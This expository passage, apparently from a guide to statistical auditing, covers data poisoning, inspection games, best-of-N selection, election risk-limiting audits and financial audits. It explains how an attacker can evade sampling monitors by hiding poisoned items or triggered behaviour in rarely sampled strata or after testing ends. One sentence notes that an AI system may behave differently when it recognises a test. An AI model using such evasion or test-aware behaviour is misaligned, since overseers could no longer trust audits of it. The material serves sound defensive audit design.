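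If training on labelled examples makes the model follow the rule, then that training is a method for learning the rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same method and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the model can't learn it from the poisoned data either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together for the easy rule, and both stayed at chance for the cryptographically hard one.

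This is a useful limit on what poisoning can do, but it doesn't make the September certificate reliable. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and a sample of ordinary traffic contains none before the attack. Kaneko suggests that these examples would come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting that a model has a trigger.

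### Hiding bad items in a finished archive

An attacker who tampers with a finished archive, such as a set of training data, has less freedom than one who controls future traffic, because every bad item already exists when the inspector draws the sample. If 250 documents are poisoned, a simple random sample of 1.2% of all documents has a 95% chance of including at least one, wherever the attacker put them. For the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, that sample would contain about three billion tokens. Only a program could read that much, and it would have to be able to recognise a poisoned document.

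Where the falsified letters sit in the archive matters once the reviewer samples some parts more heavily than others. Suppose the electricity company's 100,000 letters consist of 90,000 to households and 10,000 to businesses, and a dishonest employee has falsified 500. The reviewer reads 300 letters. The table gives the chance that none of them is falsified.

| Sample | All 500 among the household letters | All 500 among the business letters |
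|---|---|---|
| 300 from the whole archive | 22% | 22% |
| 250 household, 50 business | 25% | 8% |
| 270 household, 30 business | 22% | 21% |

With the second plan, an employee who knows the sample sizes will falsify household letters and escape 25% of the time. The reviewer reads one business letter in 200 but only one household letter in 360. If f is the share of a stratum that the reviewer reads, D bad letters in it escape with a probability of roughly

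e^(−fD)

The employee has the best chance of escape by putting all the bad letters in the stratum with the lowest f, the share of its letters that are read. Spreading them over both strata would only increase the risk of being caught. With 300 readings for 100,000 letters, the lowest f can't exceed 0.3%, and it reaches 0.3% only if f is the same in both strata. Sampling in proportion to size is therefore the best protection against deliberate placement when a bad letter does equal harm in either stratum. The company may still want more business letters in the sample, for example to estimate their error rate separately. Here, that would raise the employee's best chance of escape slightly, from 22% to 25%.

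Predictable sampling is much worse. If the reviewer always reads the first 300 letters of the month, the employee can leave those alone and never be caught. The same is true if the employee can predict the random numbers, which is one reason election auditors generate theirs in public.

### Inspection games

Dodge and Romig designed their sampling plans for factories, where nobody was placing defects to avoid detection. When someone chooses where to put the defects, the inspector needs game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector verifies that another party, the inspectee, follows certain rules. The inspectee may gain by breaking them, and the inspector can check only part of what the inspectee does. Serious work on these games began in the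 early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of how to verify treaties. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the subject as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspectee can manipulate the data. In *Statistical Acceptance Sampling in a Competitive Environment*, for instance, a thief of nuclear material controls the average of the stock differences that a defender uses to infer whether any is missing.

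Ticket inspection is a simple case. Suppose a fare is €3, the fine for travelling without a ticket is €60, and checking one passenger costs €1. A passenger who cares only about money will pay if the expected fine exceeds the fare, so the operator has to check one passenger in 20. Nobody would pay if it checked fewer, and if it checked more, everyone would pay and most of the checks would be wasted. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the operator checks one passenger in 20 and one in 60 travels without a ticket. At that rate, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks.

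In Munich, the fare, the fine and the frequency of checks were close to the model's solution, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, according to a 1997 newspaper report. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because the checks were not purely random, since regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. An AI system that can recognise a test may likewise behave differently during the test than in ordinary use.

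Game theory also changes the advice on strata when violations are more profitable in some than in others. Avenhaus reports from work on arms control that inspectors should put more effort into the more profitable strata. Suppose falsifying 500 business letters would earn the employee twice as much as falsifying 500 household letters. If the reviewer reads about 258 household and 42 business letters, the employee has a 24% chance of the smaller gain or a 12% chance of the larger one, and so has no reason to prefer either. The plan with 250 household and 50 business letters would be right if the business letters were worth about three times as much as the household letters.

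The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces this problem when it checks that states have not diverted nuclear material. The agency usually plans its sampling one stratum at a time and assumes that the diverter chooses the number of items there that is hardest to detect. But a diverter can also combine material from several strata. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) works out the worst case for an invented but realistic enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium in three strata.

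The diverter's best plan used two of the strata. It took nearly all the material from one of the 500 cylinders of enriched uranium. The inspectors measure 44 of those, so they would notice 8.8% of the time. The rest came from the 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, where the chance of detection was 2.6%. By the paper's formulas, the safest way to take that part is to skim about 0.3% from each of more than 200 cylinders, because most of the instruments can't register such a small loss. The chance that the inspectors detect either theft is

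1 − (1 − 0.088)(1 − 0.026)

or about 11.2%. The figure depends on the precision of the measurements as well as on the sample sizes. An opponent who knows which defects an inspector tends to miss will choose those, so a sensitivity measured on accidental errors may be far too high for deliberate ones.

### Inspections over time

An opponent can also choose when to act. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two months, and the inspectee, who can see whether the visit has happened, plans one violation. The inspectee would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the month, the inspectee should wait until the second month and commit the violation only if the visit has already happened. It will then succeed half the time and never be caught.

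The inspector does better by visiting in the first month with a probability of only one in three and otherwise saving the visit for later. An immediate violation then succeeds two times in three and is otherwise caught, for an average gain of one-third of the prize. Waiting also gains one-third on average, compared with one-half under the coin toss.

In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) solves this game for any number of periods, visits and intended violations. In his version, the inspector's best probabilities don't depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This helps because an inspector can't know about violations in months without a visit. Von Stengel also finds that if the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance, announcing the probabilities but not the dates, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any visits remain.

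If a company tests its chatbot only before launch, an attacker with a trigger can wait until the test is over. The company could instead keep reading a random 0.3% of conversations for as long as the chatbot is in use. If an attacker sent 1,000 triggered messages, a reviewer would then have a 95% chance of reading at least one, whether they arrived in a week or over several years. An attacker who needs only ten fraudulent refunds would still probably go undetected. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those ten, the reviewer would have to read about 26% of all conversations and recognise the fraud on seeing it.

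## Selection by an imperfect scorer

Errors can be concentrated even when nobody places them deliberately. Suppose that, to improve its letters, the electricity company has the model write 100 drafts of each one. A second model scores the drafts, and the company posts the one with the highest score. One draft in 200 promises a refund that the customer isn't owed, and the scoring model gives these drafts its highest scores. A reviewer who reads a random sample of drafts will report an error rate of about 0.5%. But the company posts a bad letter whenever at least one of the 100 drafts contains the promise, which happens 39% of the time.

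The reviewer sampled the wrong population, because customers receive only the picks. Let p be the share of candidates (here, drafts) that the scorer badly overrates, and N the number of candidates it chooses from. The pick can be an overrated candidate only if there is at least one among the N, so the chance of this is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Share of candidates overrated | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
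|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

When the result is small, it is close to N × p, so the possible gap between the audit and the picks grows in proportion to N. The worst case occurs when the scorer ranks every overrated candidate above all the others. If it ranks them all at the bottom, the pick is overrated only when all N candidates are, which almost never happens. The reviewer's 0.5% is therefore compatible with any error rate in the posted letters from almost zero to 39%.

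Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove these results for searches in which a model's predictions replace costly experiments. They mention a project that screened millions of candidate crystals by predicted stability. Researchers using a robotic laboratory guided by the rankings reported dozens of new compounds, but others concluded that most were misidentified or already known.

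### Why accuracy does not guarantee good picks

People often judge a scorer by how close its scores are to the true values on average. One common measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. A scorer gives every candidate its true value except for one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. Its R² is 0.9995, but the candidate it scores highest is worthless. Conversely, if two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and a scorer gives them 0 and 11, its R² is −199, but it scores the better candidate highest.

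Two scorers can have the same mean squared error, yet one selects the best candidate and the other selects a worthless one. Suppose one of 100 candidates is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The first scorer is off by 0.2 on every candidate, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It still selects the best candidate, which scores at least 0.8 while the others score at most 0.2. The second scorer is right on 99 candidates but gives one worthless candidate a 2, and so selects it. Both scorers have a mean squared error of 0.04.

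Even with an unbiased scorer, the highest score is likely to overstate the candidate's quality, because it tends to belong to a candidate with a large upward error. If all candidates are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the pick's score will exceed its true value by, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In this case the pick is no worse than the alternatives, but anyone who relies on its score will expect too much of it.

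A scorer has to rank candidates in the right order to make good picks. Ma and Zhao prove that its pick from any pool is within a chosen tolerance of the best candidate if and only if it never scores the worse of two candidates higher when their true values differ by more than that tolerance. Such a reversal would cause a bad pick in a pool of just those two candidates, and without one, the best candidate in any pool outscores every candidate that is worse by more than the tolerance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) has a related result for language models, that no scorer picks better answers than one that ranks all outputs correctly.

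Checking whether the scorer ordered one close pair correctly takes about as many experiments as comparing the pair directly, so auditing the scorer saves work only if the result applies to many future picks.

### Auditing the picks

Suppose the company wants to use a random sample of drafts to guarantee that at most 1% of picks are overrated when N is 100. It would have to show that p is below about 0.01%, so the reviewer would need to read about 30,000 drafts and find none overrated.

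A cleverer analysis can't make a much smaller random sample sufficient. Suppose the scorer gives its highest scores to one draft in 5,000. If these drafts are excellent, the scorer is safe, but if they are terrible, about 2% of its picks are bad. We can't tell which is true from a random sample until it includes one of these drafts, which takes 5,000 drafts on average.

Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the scorer's picks. In each round, the company generates 100 drafts, the scorer chooses one, and the reviewer reads only that draft. Each chosen draft is a random draw from the population of picks, so if 300 rounds produce no bad picks, the audit certifies that at most about 1% of picks are bad. The model writes 30,000 drafts, but the reviewer reads only 300. The method requires no assumptions about how the scorer works.

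The scorer can't carry out this audit itself. Suppose the scorer predicts a value of 1 for a candidate worth 0 and a value of 0 for a candidate worth 1, and a program treats every prediction as a new measurement. As the scorer repeats its predictions, the program's margin of error shrinks until it certifies the worthless candidate, though no one has checked either candidate's actual value. The same thing happens when a company treats an LLM judge's repeated verdicts as independent evidence.

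The 300 rounds certify that the scorer seldom badly overrates its picks, but they don't certify that its picks are the best available. A scorer that gave every draft a very low score would pass, because it would overrate nothing. If the company only wants to avoid sending wrong letters, it can count every wrong letter as a bad pick, and 300 rounds are enough.

Certifying that picks are close to the best in their pool takes many more true evaluations. The scorer might put half of all drafts at the bottom of its ranking, with one small group of excellent drafts among them. If thousands of groups look equally likely to be the excellent one, the auditor has to search them without knowing where to start. Ma and Zhao prove that every audit method faces this problem. Their own method would take about 60,000 true evaluations to certify a failure rate of 1% when N is 100.

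### Experiments on three design tasks

To measure how often picks were bad, Ma and Zhao needed tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate. Two tasks were to choose the settings of a standard machine-learning method, from 1,152 combinations in one task and 576 in the other. The third was to choose among the 15,625 small neural networks in NAS-Bench-201, a public benchmark. A candidate's true value was its accuracy after training. The scorers learned from 40 to 400 candidates, then picked from random pools of up to 1,000.

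No scorer's failure rate exceeded the ceiling of 1 − (1 − p)^N, as arithmetic guarantees, but two scorers with nearly the same p failed at very different rates. They were built by the same recipe for the same task and overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. In pools of 1,000, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did. An overrated candidate does harm only if its inflated score puts it at the top, and a random audit doesn't show whether it will.

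Ma and Zhao report overrating rates mostly between 5% and 33%. Even at 5%, the ceiling for a pool of 100 is above 99%, so the experiments provide little evidence about errors as rare as the 0.5% in the letters example.

Ma and Zhao also fitted 432 scorers to see which measurements predict the loss from a bad pick, which is the true value of the best candidate in the pool minus the true value of the pick. The rank correlation between R² and this loss ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the task and the training data. For an audit statistic based on picks, the correlation was 0.89 to 0.99, or 0.80 to 0.94 with only 120 rounds per scorer. As they acknowledge, the audit simulates the process it is supposed to predict, so a high correlation is expected. The more useful finding is that the correlation for R² was below 0.4 on the neural networks.

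A smaller experiment with 16 set-ups compared the audit of picks with conformal prediction, a standard calibration method. The conformal method measured how much the scorer had overrated each of 120 random candidates, then chose a margin at least as large as the overrating for about 80% of them. Subtracting this margin from a candidate's score gives a floor that the true value should fall below only 20% of the time. On new random candidates, the true value fell below the floor 12% to 23% of the time, as intended. On picks from pools of 100, it did so 0% to 99% of the time, depending on the set-up.

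The audit of picks also used 120 true evaluations, and it took the 12th-lowest value as a floor for all future picks. Eleven of the audited picks, about a tenth, were below that floor. If more than 20% of all picks were below it, the audit should have included at least 24 of them. The method is therefore cautious by design, and in the experiment between 4% and 15% of later picks were below the floor. That caution can't explain the other method's 99%, which arose because random candidates were a poor guide to the picks. Ma and Zhao note that newer conformal methods account for selection, and they prefer those methods when the methods' assumptions hold.

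Checking the highest-ranked candidates is also an efficient way to repair a scorer. In simulated tasks, Ma and Zhao damaged a perfect scorer by making it overrate some candidates, then replaced its scores with true values one at a time. Starting from the top of the ranking, they restored an acceptable failure rate after 50 to 530 corrections. Correcting randomly chosen candidates never restored it, even after 6,400 corrections.

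### When the certificate lapses

A certificate from this audit, which Ma and Zhao call a licence, covers one trained scorer, one pool size and one source of candidates. Retraining the scorer voids it, because two scorers trained with the same recipe can behave very differently. A change in the candidates can also void it. In theory, even a small change could matter, because each pool has N chances to include one of the new candidates, which the scorer could then pick.

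The actual decline was gradual when Ma and Zhao mixed more weak networks into the pools. The failure rate first exceeded the permitted 20% when the mix of candidates shifted by about 20%, and it reached 27% at a shift of 39%. Adding weak candidates is a mild test, though, because a scorer seldom picks them. Repeating the 120-round audit on the new mix restored a valid certificate in all 48 cases.

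The paper is a preprint, and its experiment code was not yet public when it appeared. Its candidates are model settings and network designs with a measurable true value, not pieces of text. The figure of 300 rounds assumes that the reviewer never misses a bad pick.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Language model developers use the same kind of selection to get better answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N answers to a request, and a verifier or a reward model selects one. A verifier may accept or reject each answer, for example by running tests on a program. A reward model gives each answer a score meant to reflect its quality.

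With an accept-or-reject verifier, a system can submit one of the accepted answers at random, or none if the verifier rejects them all. When N is large, the verifier almost always accepts something, and the share of submitted answers that are correct approaches

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

where r is the share of the model's answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) both derive this limit.

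The limit can be very low for hard requests. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table compares an easy request, which the model answers correctly 80% of the time, with a hard one, which it answers correctly 2% of the time.

| Answers generated | Chance of submitting a wrong answer, easy request | Hard request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 60% |
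| 50 | 2.6% | 84% |

With one attempt at the hard request, the system usually submits nothing. As the number of attempts, N, grows, it submits more correct answers, but many more wrong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below 10.

Both conditions in this example occur in published data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 mathematics problems that Iyengar examined, and verifiers often accept wrong answers. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges, so adding judges hardly improved selection. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage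 points.

A verifier's error rate can also change when the company replaces the model that writes the answers. A benchmark's basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a fixed set of tests has more trouble catching them. Iyengar found a similar effect with most of 19 reward models, but adjusting each one's passing score to the new model eliminated it.

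### When more candidates make the pick worse

If the system submits the answer with the highest score, its success depends on how reliable the highest scores are. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) states that, for a single request, the pick is correct only if the best-scoring correct answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Both scores tend to rise with more candidates, so accuracy can improve or decline.

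In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers per question and used a reward model called OASST to choose one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy first rose and then fell.

| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
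| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

In one example, the reward model gave the highest of 1,000 scores to a long, orderly solution that mixed up two people's amounts of laundry. As with the drafts that promise a refund, an unusual answer can reach the top because the scorer overrates it. The generator is small and the reward model is old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems, but two newer reward models of similar size also declined on GSM8K.

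Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by penalising unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, then subtracted a penalty from an answer's score when the prediction was poor. At 512 candidates, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty and the reward model together raised accuracy to 11.0%, but the penalty alone raised it to 22.1%, so including the reward model lowered accuracy. The penalty also favours answers in the required format, which may explain part of the gain.

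*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that other researchers have had varying success with combining several reward models or limiting how far selection can move from the model's usual answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably removes the problem when success means winning pairwise comparisons between answers.

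Selection often helps when the scorer is good or there are few candidates. Iyengar reports that Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect verifiers, picked a correct answer for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems when choosing among 4 to 64 candidates. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single LLM judge. A scorer that works well on one kind of request can therefore be a poor choice for another.

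The gains on software tasks are smaller. For each of 500 programming problems in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three leading models each wrote a fix and a fourth model chose among them. The chosen fixes worked for 78.2% of problems, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 76.8% for the best one. A perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that, with 16 candidates per problem, the choice of verifier changed the success rate by five to seven percentage points. The best verifier checked each fix against a list of criteria written for the problem.

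The language-model evidence therefore supports part of Ma and Zhao's argument. Selection can concentrate a scorer's mistakes in the answers people receive, especially on hard requests or with many candidates, but not always. These studies don't directly test the ceiling, because they measure wrong selections rather than the share of candidates that a scorer badly overrates.

A company can audit a best-of-N system the same way as the letters. It draws 300 requests at random from its traffic, runs the whole system on each, and has people check only the final answers. The audit must use the same N as the live system, because a scorer that picks well from 16 answers may pick badly from 512.

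The people who check the picks also need a stricter test than the one used to select them. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a wrong program that passed all of a benchmark's tests and failed only on a newly generated input. If a company selects programs with incomplete tests and then audits the picks with the same tests, every pick will pass.

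## Election audits: sampling designed for error and fraud

A company that audits its own AI system draws the sample, keeps the records and announces the result, so outsiders have to trust it at every step. Election officials can't ask for that much trust, because the losing side has reason to doubt whoever ran the count. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the risk-limiting audit in 2008 to give strong evidence even to people who suspect error or fraud.

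Machines count most paper ballots in the United States, and they can report the wrong winner because of a programming error, a misread mark or tampering. In a risk-limiting audit, people draw ballots at random and read them until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's result.

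*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever the cause. With a risk limit of 10%, a wrong outcome leads to a full count at least 90% of the time. The chance that the final result is wrong also depends on how often machines report the wrong winner, though people sometimes confuse it with the risk limit. The audit can't change a correct outcome, because a full count would confirm it.

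### Reading ballots until the winner is confirmed

The simplest version is ballot polling, in which auditors need to know only who won and by how much. In Lindeman and Stark's example, a candidate reportedly received 60% of the valid votes and the risk limit is 10%. The auditors keep a score, T, which starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot that shows a vote for the reported winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. They confirm the result if T rises above 9.9 and count all the ballots if it falls below 0.011.

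| Ballots read | Votes for the reported winner | T | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 10.1 | Stop, winner confirmed |
| 100 | 60 | 7.3 | Keep reading |
| 120 | 72 | 10.9 | Stop, winner confirmed |
| 100 | 50 | 0.19 | Keep reading |
| 280 | 140 | 0.0099 | Count every ballot |

Each multiplier is the probability of drawing that kind of vote if the winner's true share is 59%, divided by its probability in a tie. The 59% is one point below the reported share, to leave some slack. The multiplier is 0.59/0.50 = 1.18 for a vote for the winner and 0.41/0.50 = 0.82 for a vote for someone else.

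Auditors who ran an ordinary significance test after every ballot, and stopped at the first favourable result, would sooner or later confirm any winner. The company that draws fresh samples of 300 letters until one is clean makes the same mistake. T avoids this problem because it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the election was a tie, each valid ballot is equally likely to raise or lower T by 18%, so T's expected value stays at 1. If the reported winner lost, T tends to fall.

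T is never negative. If more than one such audit in ten reached a score of 10, the average score at stopping would be above 1 even if all the other audits ended at zero, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 10%, however often the auditors look at the score and whenever they stop. This is Ville's inequality, and a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) derives the risk limit from the same property. For other risk limits, the threshold is one divided by the limit, so 20 for a limit of 5%. Lindeman and Stark can use 9.9 instead of 10 because their procedure also has a lower stopping point.

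Statisticians call a score like T an e-value. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the claim. An e-process is a series of such scores that stays valid no matter when sampling stops.

The work depends mainly on the margin. If m is the winner's lead as a share of the votes in a two-candidate race and α is the risk limit, auditors need on average about

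2 × ln(1/α) / m²

ballots. For a lead of 5% and a risk limit of 5%, *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) puts this at about 2,400. Halving the lead quadruples the number, but the number of ballots cast hardly matters. When Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, the reported lead in the Senate race was nearly 1.2 million out of about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). By the formula, ballot polling with a 10% risk limit would confirm a lead of that size after about 320 ballots on average.

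### Comparing ballots with the machine's record

If the voting system keeps a record of how it read each ballot, auditors can compare that record with the paper. For a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires checking 4.8/m ballots if there are no discrepancies, where m is the lead as a fraction of the ballots cast. A lead of 5% therefore requires 96 ballots, compared with about 1,800 for ballot polling. A machine that gives a loser's vote to the winner changes the lead by two votes, so a false lead of 5% requires misreadings on at least 2.5% of the ballots. The clean-sample formula gives the chance that 96 random ballots include none of them as 0.975^96, or about 9%.

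Discrepancies lengthen the audit but don't end it. At the same margin, each ballot that the machine wrongly switched from a loser to the winner adds 140 ballots to the required sample, and each ballot on which it missed a vote for a loser altogether adds 28.

An election audit has an easier task than most audits of AI outputs, because only the totals decide the winner. A misread ballot changes the totals by the same amount in any precinct, so a cheat gains nothing by concentrating misreadings where few people will look. This protection is strongest when auditors draw single ballots from the whole contest. If they draw whole precincts, the ballots come in clusters and auditors learn less per ballot. Lindeman and Stark note that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 random precincts.

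### Protecting the draw

Auditors draw their sample using a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots are in each container. If the list comes from the voting system, ballots the system missed can be missing from the audit too. In November 2026, officials in Georgia noticed that Seminole County had reported about 388 fewer ballots than the number of voters who had checked in at its polling places. Somebody had failed to upload a memory card. IBTimes UK's *'That Is Unacceptable'* reports that the missing votes turned a 58-vote lead for the Democrat in a state House race into a 262-vote lead for the Republican, in unofficial results. If auditors had drawn only from the ballots the county had reported, they could have read every one and still confirmed the wrong leader. Officials could notice the missing ballots because the check-in records did not depend on the counting machines.

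*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) uses simple examples to show that the standard kinds of audit lose their guarantee when errors in the manifest's batch sizes are comparable to the margin. Lindeman and Stark advise auditors to check the manifest's total against the election results and to count the ballots in any container they open.

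Officials also have to commit to the machine's results before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will read. Otherwise a dishonest official could wait for the draw and correct the record for those ballots only. The electricity company could cheat the same way by fixing the 300 letters in its sample before the reviewer opened them.

The draw must be impossible to predict and easy to check. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) describes ten employees taking turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce a 20-digit number. Georgia used 20 ten-sided dice, and WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) adds that the state randomly picked the employees who rolled them. A public program uses such a number as a seed to generate a long series of ballot or batch numbers. Anyone with the seed can run the program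 and get the same series, but nobody can know the series before the roll.

### Ballots that auditors can't find

Even careful officials misfile ballots, so an auditor following the manifest might look for the 142nd ballot in a box that holds only 140. Skipping to another ballot would be unsafe, because someone may have removed the missing ones deliberately.

Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, propose that when a ballot is missing, auditors record whatever would count most heavily against the reported result. This applies the strict rule for unsettled proofs to missing ballots. In ballot polling, a missing ballot counts as a vote for every loser. In a comparison audit, it counts as a vote that the machine switched from a loser to the winner.

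The rule also covers ballots missing from the manifest. In one example, the manifest lists 22,371 ballots, and officials are sure only that voters cast no more than 24,000. Auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a missing ballot, so every real ballot, listed or not, has a number that could be drawn. When auditors can't find the ballot for a number they draw, they record a result at least as bad for the winner as any vote it could have contained. The evidence for the winner is never stronger than it would have been with a perfect list, so the risk limit holds.

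A poor list makes the audit longer, which gives officials a reason to keep good lists. In this example, nearly 7% of the draws would land on missing ballots. For a candidate with 60% of the listed votes, auditors would then need about 460 draws on average, instead of 120, for T to pass 9.9. If the missing ballots could by themselves change the winner, Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation and a full check of the manifest.

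The auditors need an upper limit on the total number of ballots, but they don't need to know how many are missing. Signatures in the poll books can provide a limit, and the number of registered voters provides a weaker one. Without a limit the method doesn't help, and Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could. *MERGE* (2024) applies their rule to a system in which people vote far from home and their paper ballots follow by post, so some arrive late or never.

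### A mayoral race in Merced

Lindeman and Stark describe an audit in Merced, California, after the November 2011 election. Voters had cast 7,120 ballots, and Stan Thurston, the reported winner of the mayoral race, led by 194 votes. The voting system couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so the county scanned them all, and Kai Wang, a doctoral student, wrote software to read the images. His totals gave the same winners, with a mayoral lead of 192 votes, or 2.7% of the ballots, so if his readings were accurate, the official winners were right too. The auditors then checked his readings against the paper ballots.

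Before the draw, the auditors posted Wang's readings on a website so anyone could verify that they didn't change. The four people present each contributed two digits to the seed. With a risk limit of 10%, 178 ballots would have been enough if there were no discrepancies, but the auditors drew 198 to allow for a couple of small ones. All 198 readings matched the paper ballots, which confirmed the winners of the mayoral race and a city council race. Ballot polling would have needed roughly 3,700 draws for the mayoral race, more than half the number of ballots cast.

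All 198 ballots in the sample matched, which showed with 90% confidence that at most about 82 of the 7,120 ballots were misread. Erasing the 192-vote lead would have taken 96 switched ballots, so the audit could confirm the winner without establishing that every ballot was read correctly.

### When the paper is wrong

All of this assumes that the paper ballots show what voters chose. Hand-marked ballots usually do, but in some places a touch-screen machine prints the ballot, and Lindeman and Stark point out that voters may not read the printout. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, even a full hand count will record the wrong choice.

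CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) explains that Georgia's machines print a list of the voter's choices next to a QR code, and that the scanner counts the code. People who hand-count these lists can catch a code that disagrees with the list, but not a wrong name that the machine put in both. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that people hand-counted over a million ballots in 20 contests and that 99.98% of the votes matched. This close match is good evidence that the scanners counted the paper accurately, but very weak evidence that voters had checked the paper.

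Ballots can also disappear or change after the election, so officials need evidence from seals, logs and ballot counts that the paper is intact. Bañuelos and Stark call a risk-limiting audit without strong evidence of this "mere theater". Sampling more ballots can't repair a bad record, just as more conversations could not help the ordering agent's gate.

### Financial records and AI predictions

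Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem, except that some items matter much more than others. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the election methods to this problem. The auditor wants to know what share of a company's recorded money is misstated. An AI system has predicted the misstatement in each transaction, but nobody knows how accurate it is on this company's records. A person can investigate any transaction to find the true figure, but this is slow.

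The auditor draws transactions with probability proportional to their value. If ten of 1,000 invoices account for half the money, each draw has a 50% chance of picking one of those ten, compared with 1% if every invoice were equally likely. When the AI's predictions are known to be accurate within a certain percentage, the auditor can focus on suspicious invoices by drawing in proportion to value times predicted misstatement. The auditor then weights each result to correct for its chance of selection, as in importance sampling.

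The auditor then bets separately against every possible answer, such as "3% of the money is misstated". If an answer is true, the bets against it are fair, so their winnings are unlikely ever to reach 20 times the stake. The auditor discards any answer for which they do. With 95% confidence, the remaining answers include the true one, whenever the auditor stops. These answers form a shrinking range that statisticians call a confidence sequence. The audit ends when the range is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide.

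Using an unreliable AI's predictions to choose transactions would be risky, because a misstated invoice that it judged perfect would have no chance of selection. When the AI's accuracy isn't guaranteed, Shekhar and colleagues therefore sample transactions by value alone and use the predictions only to reduce the noise in the estimate. The method estimates during the audit how closely the predictions match the findings, and gives the predictions little weight if the match is poor. PPI++ similarly gives little weight to an uninformative judge.

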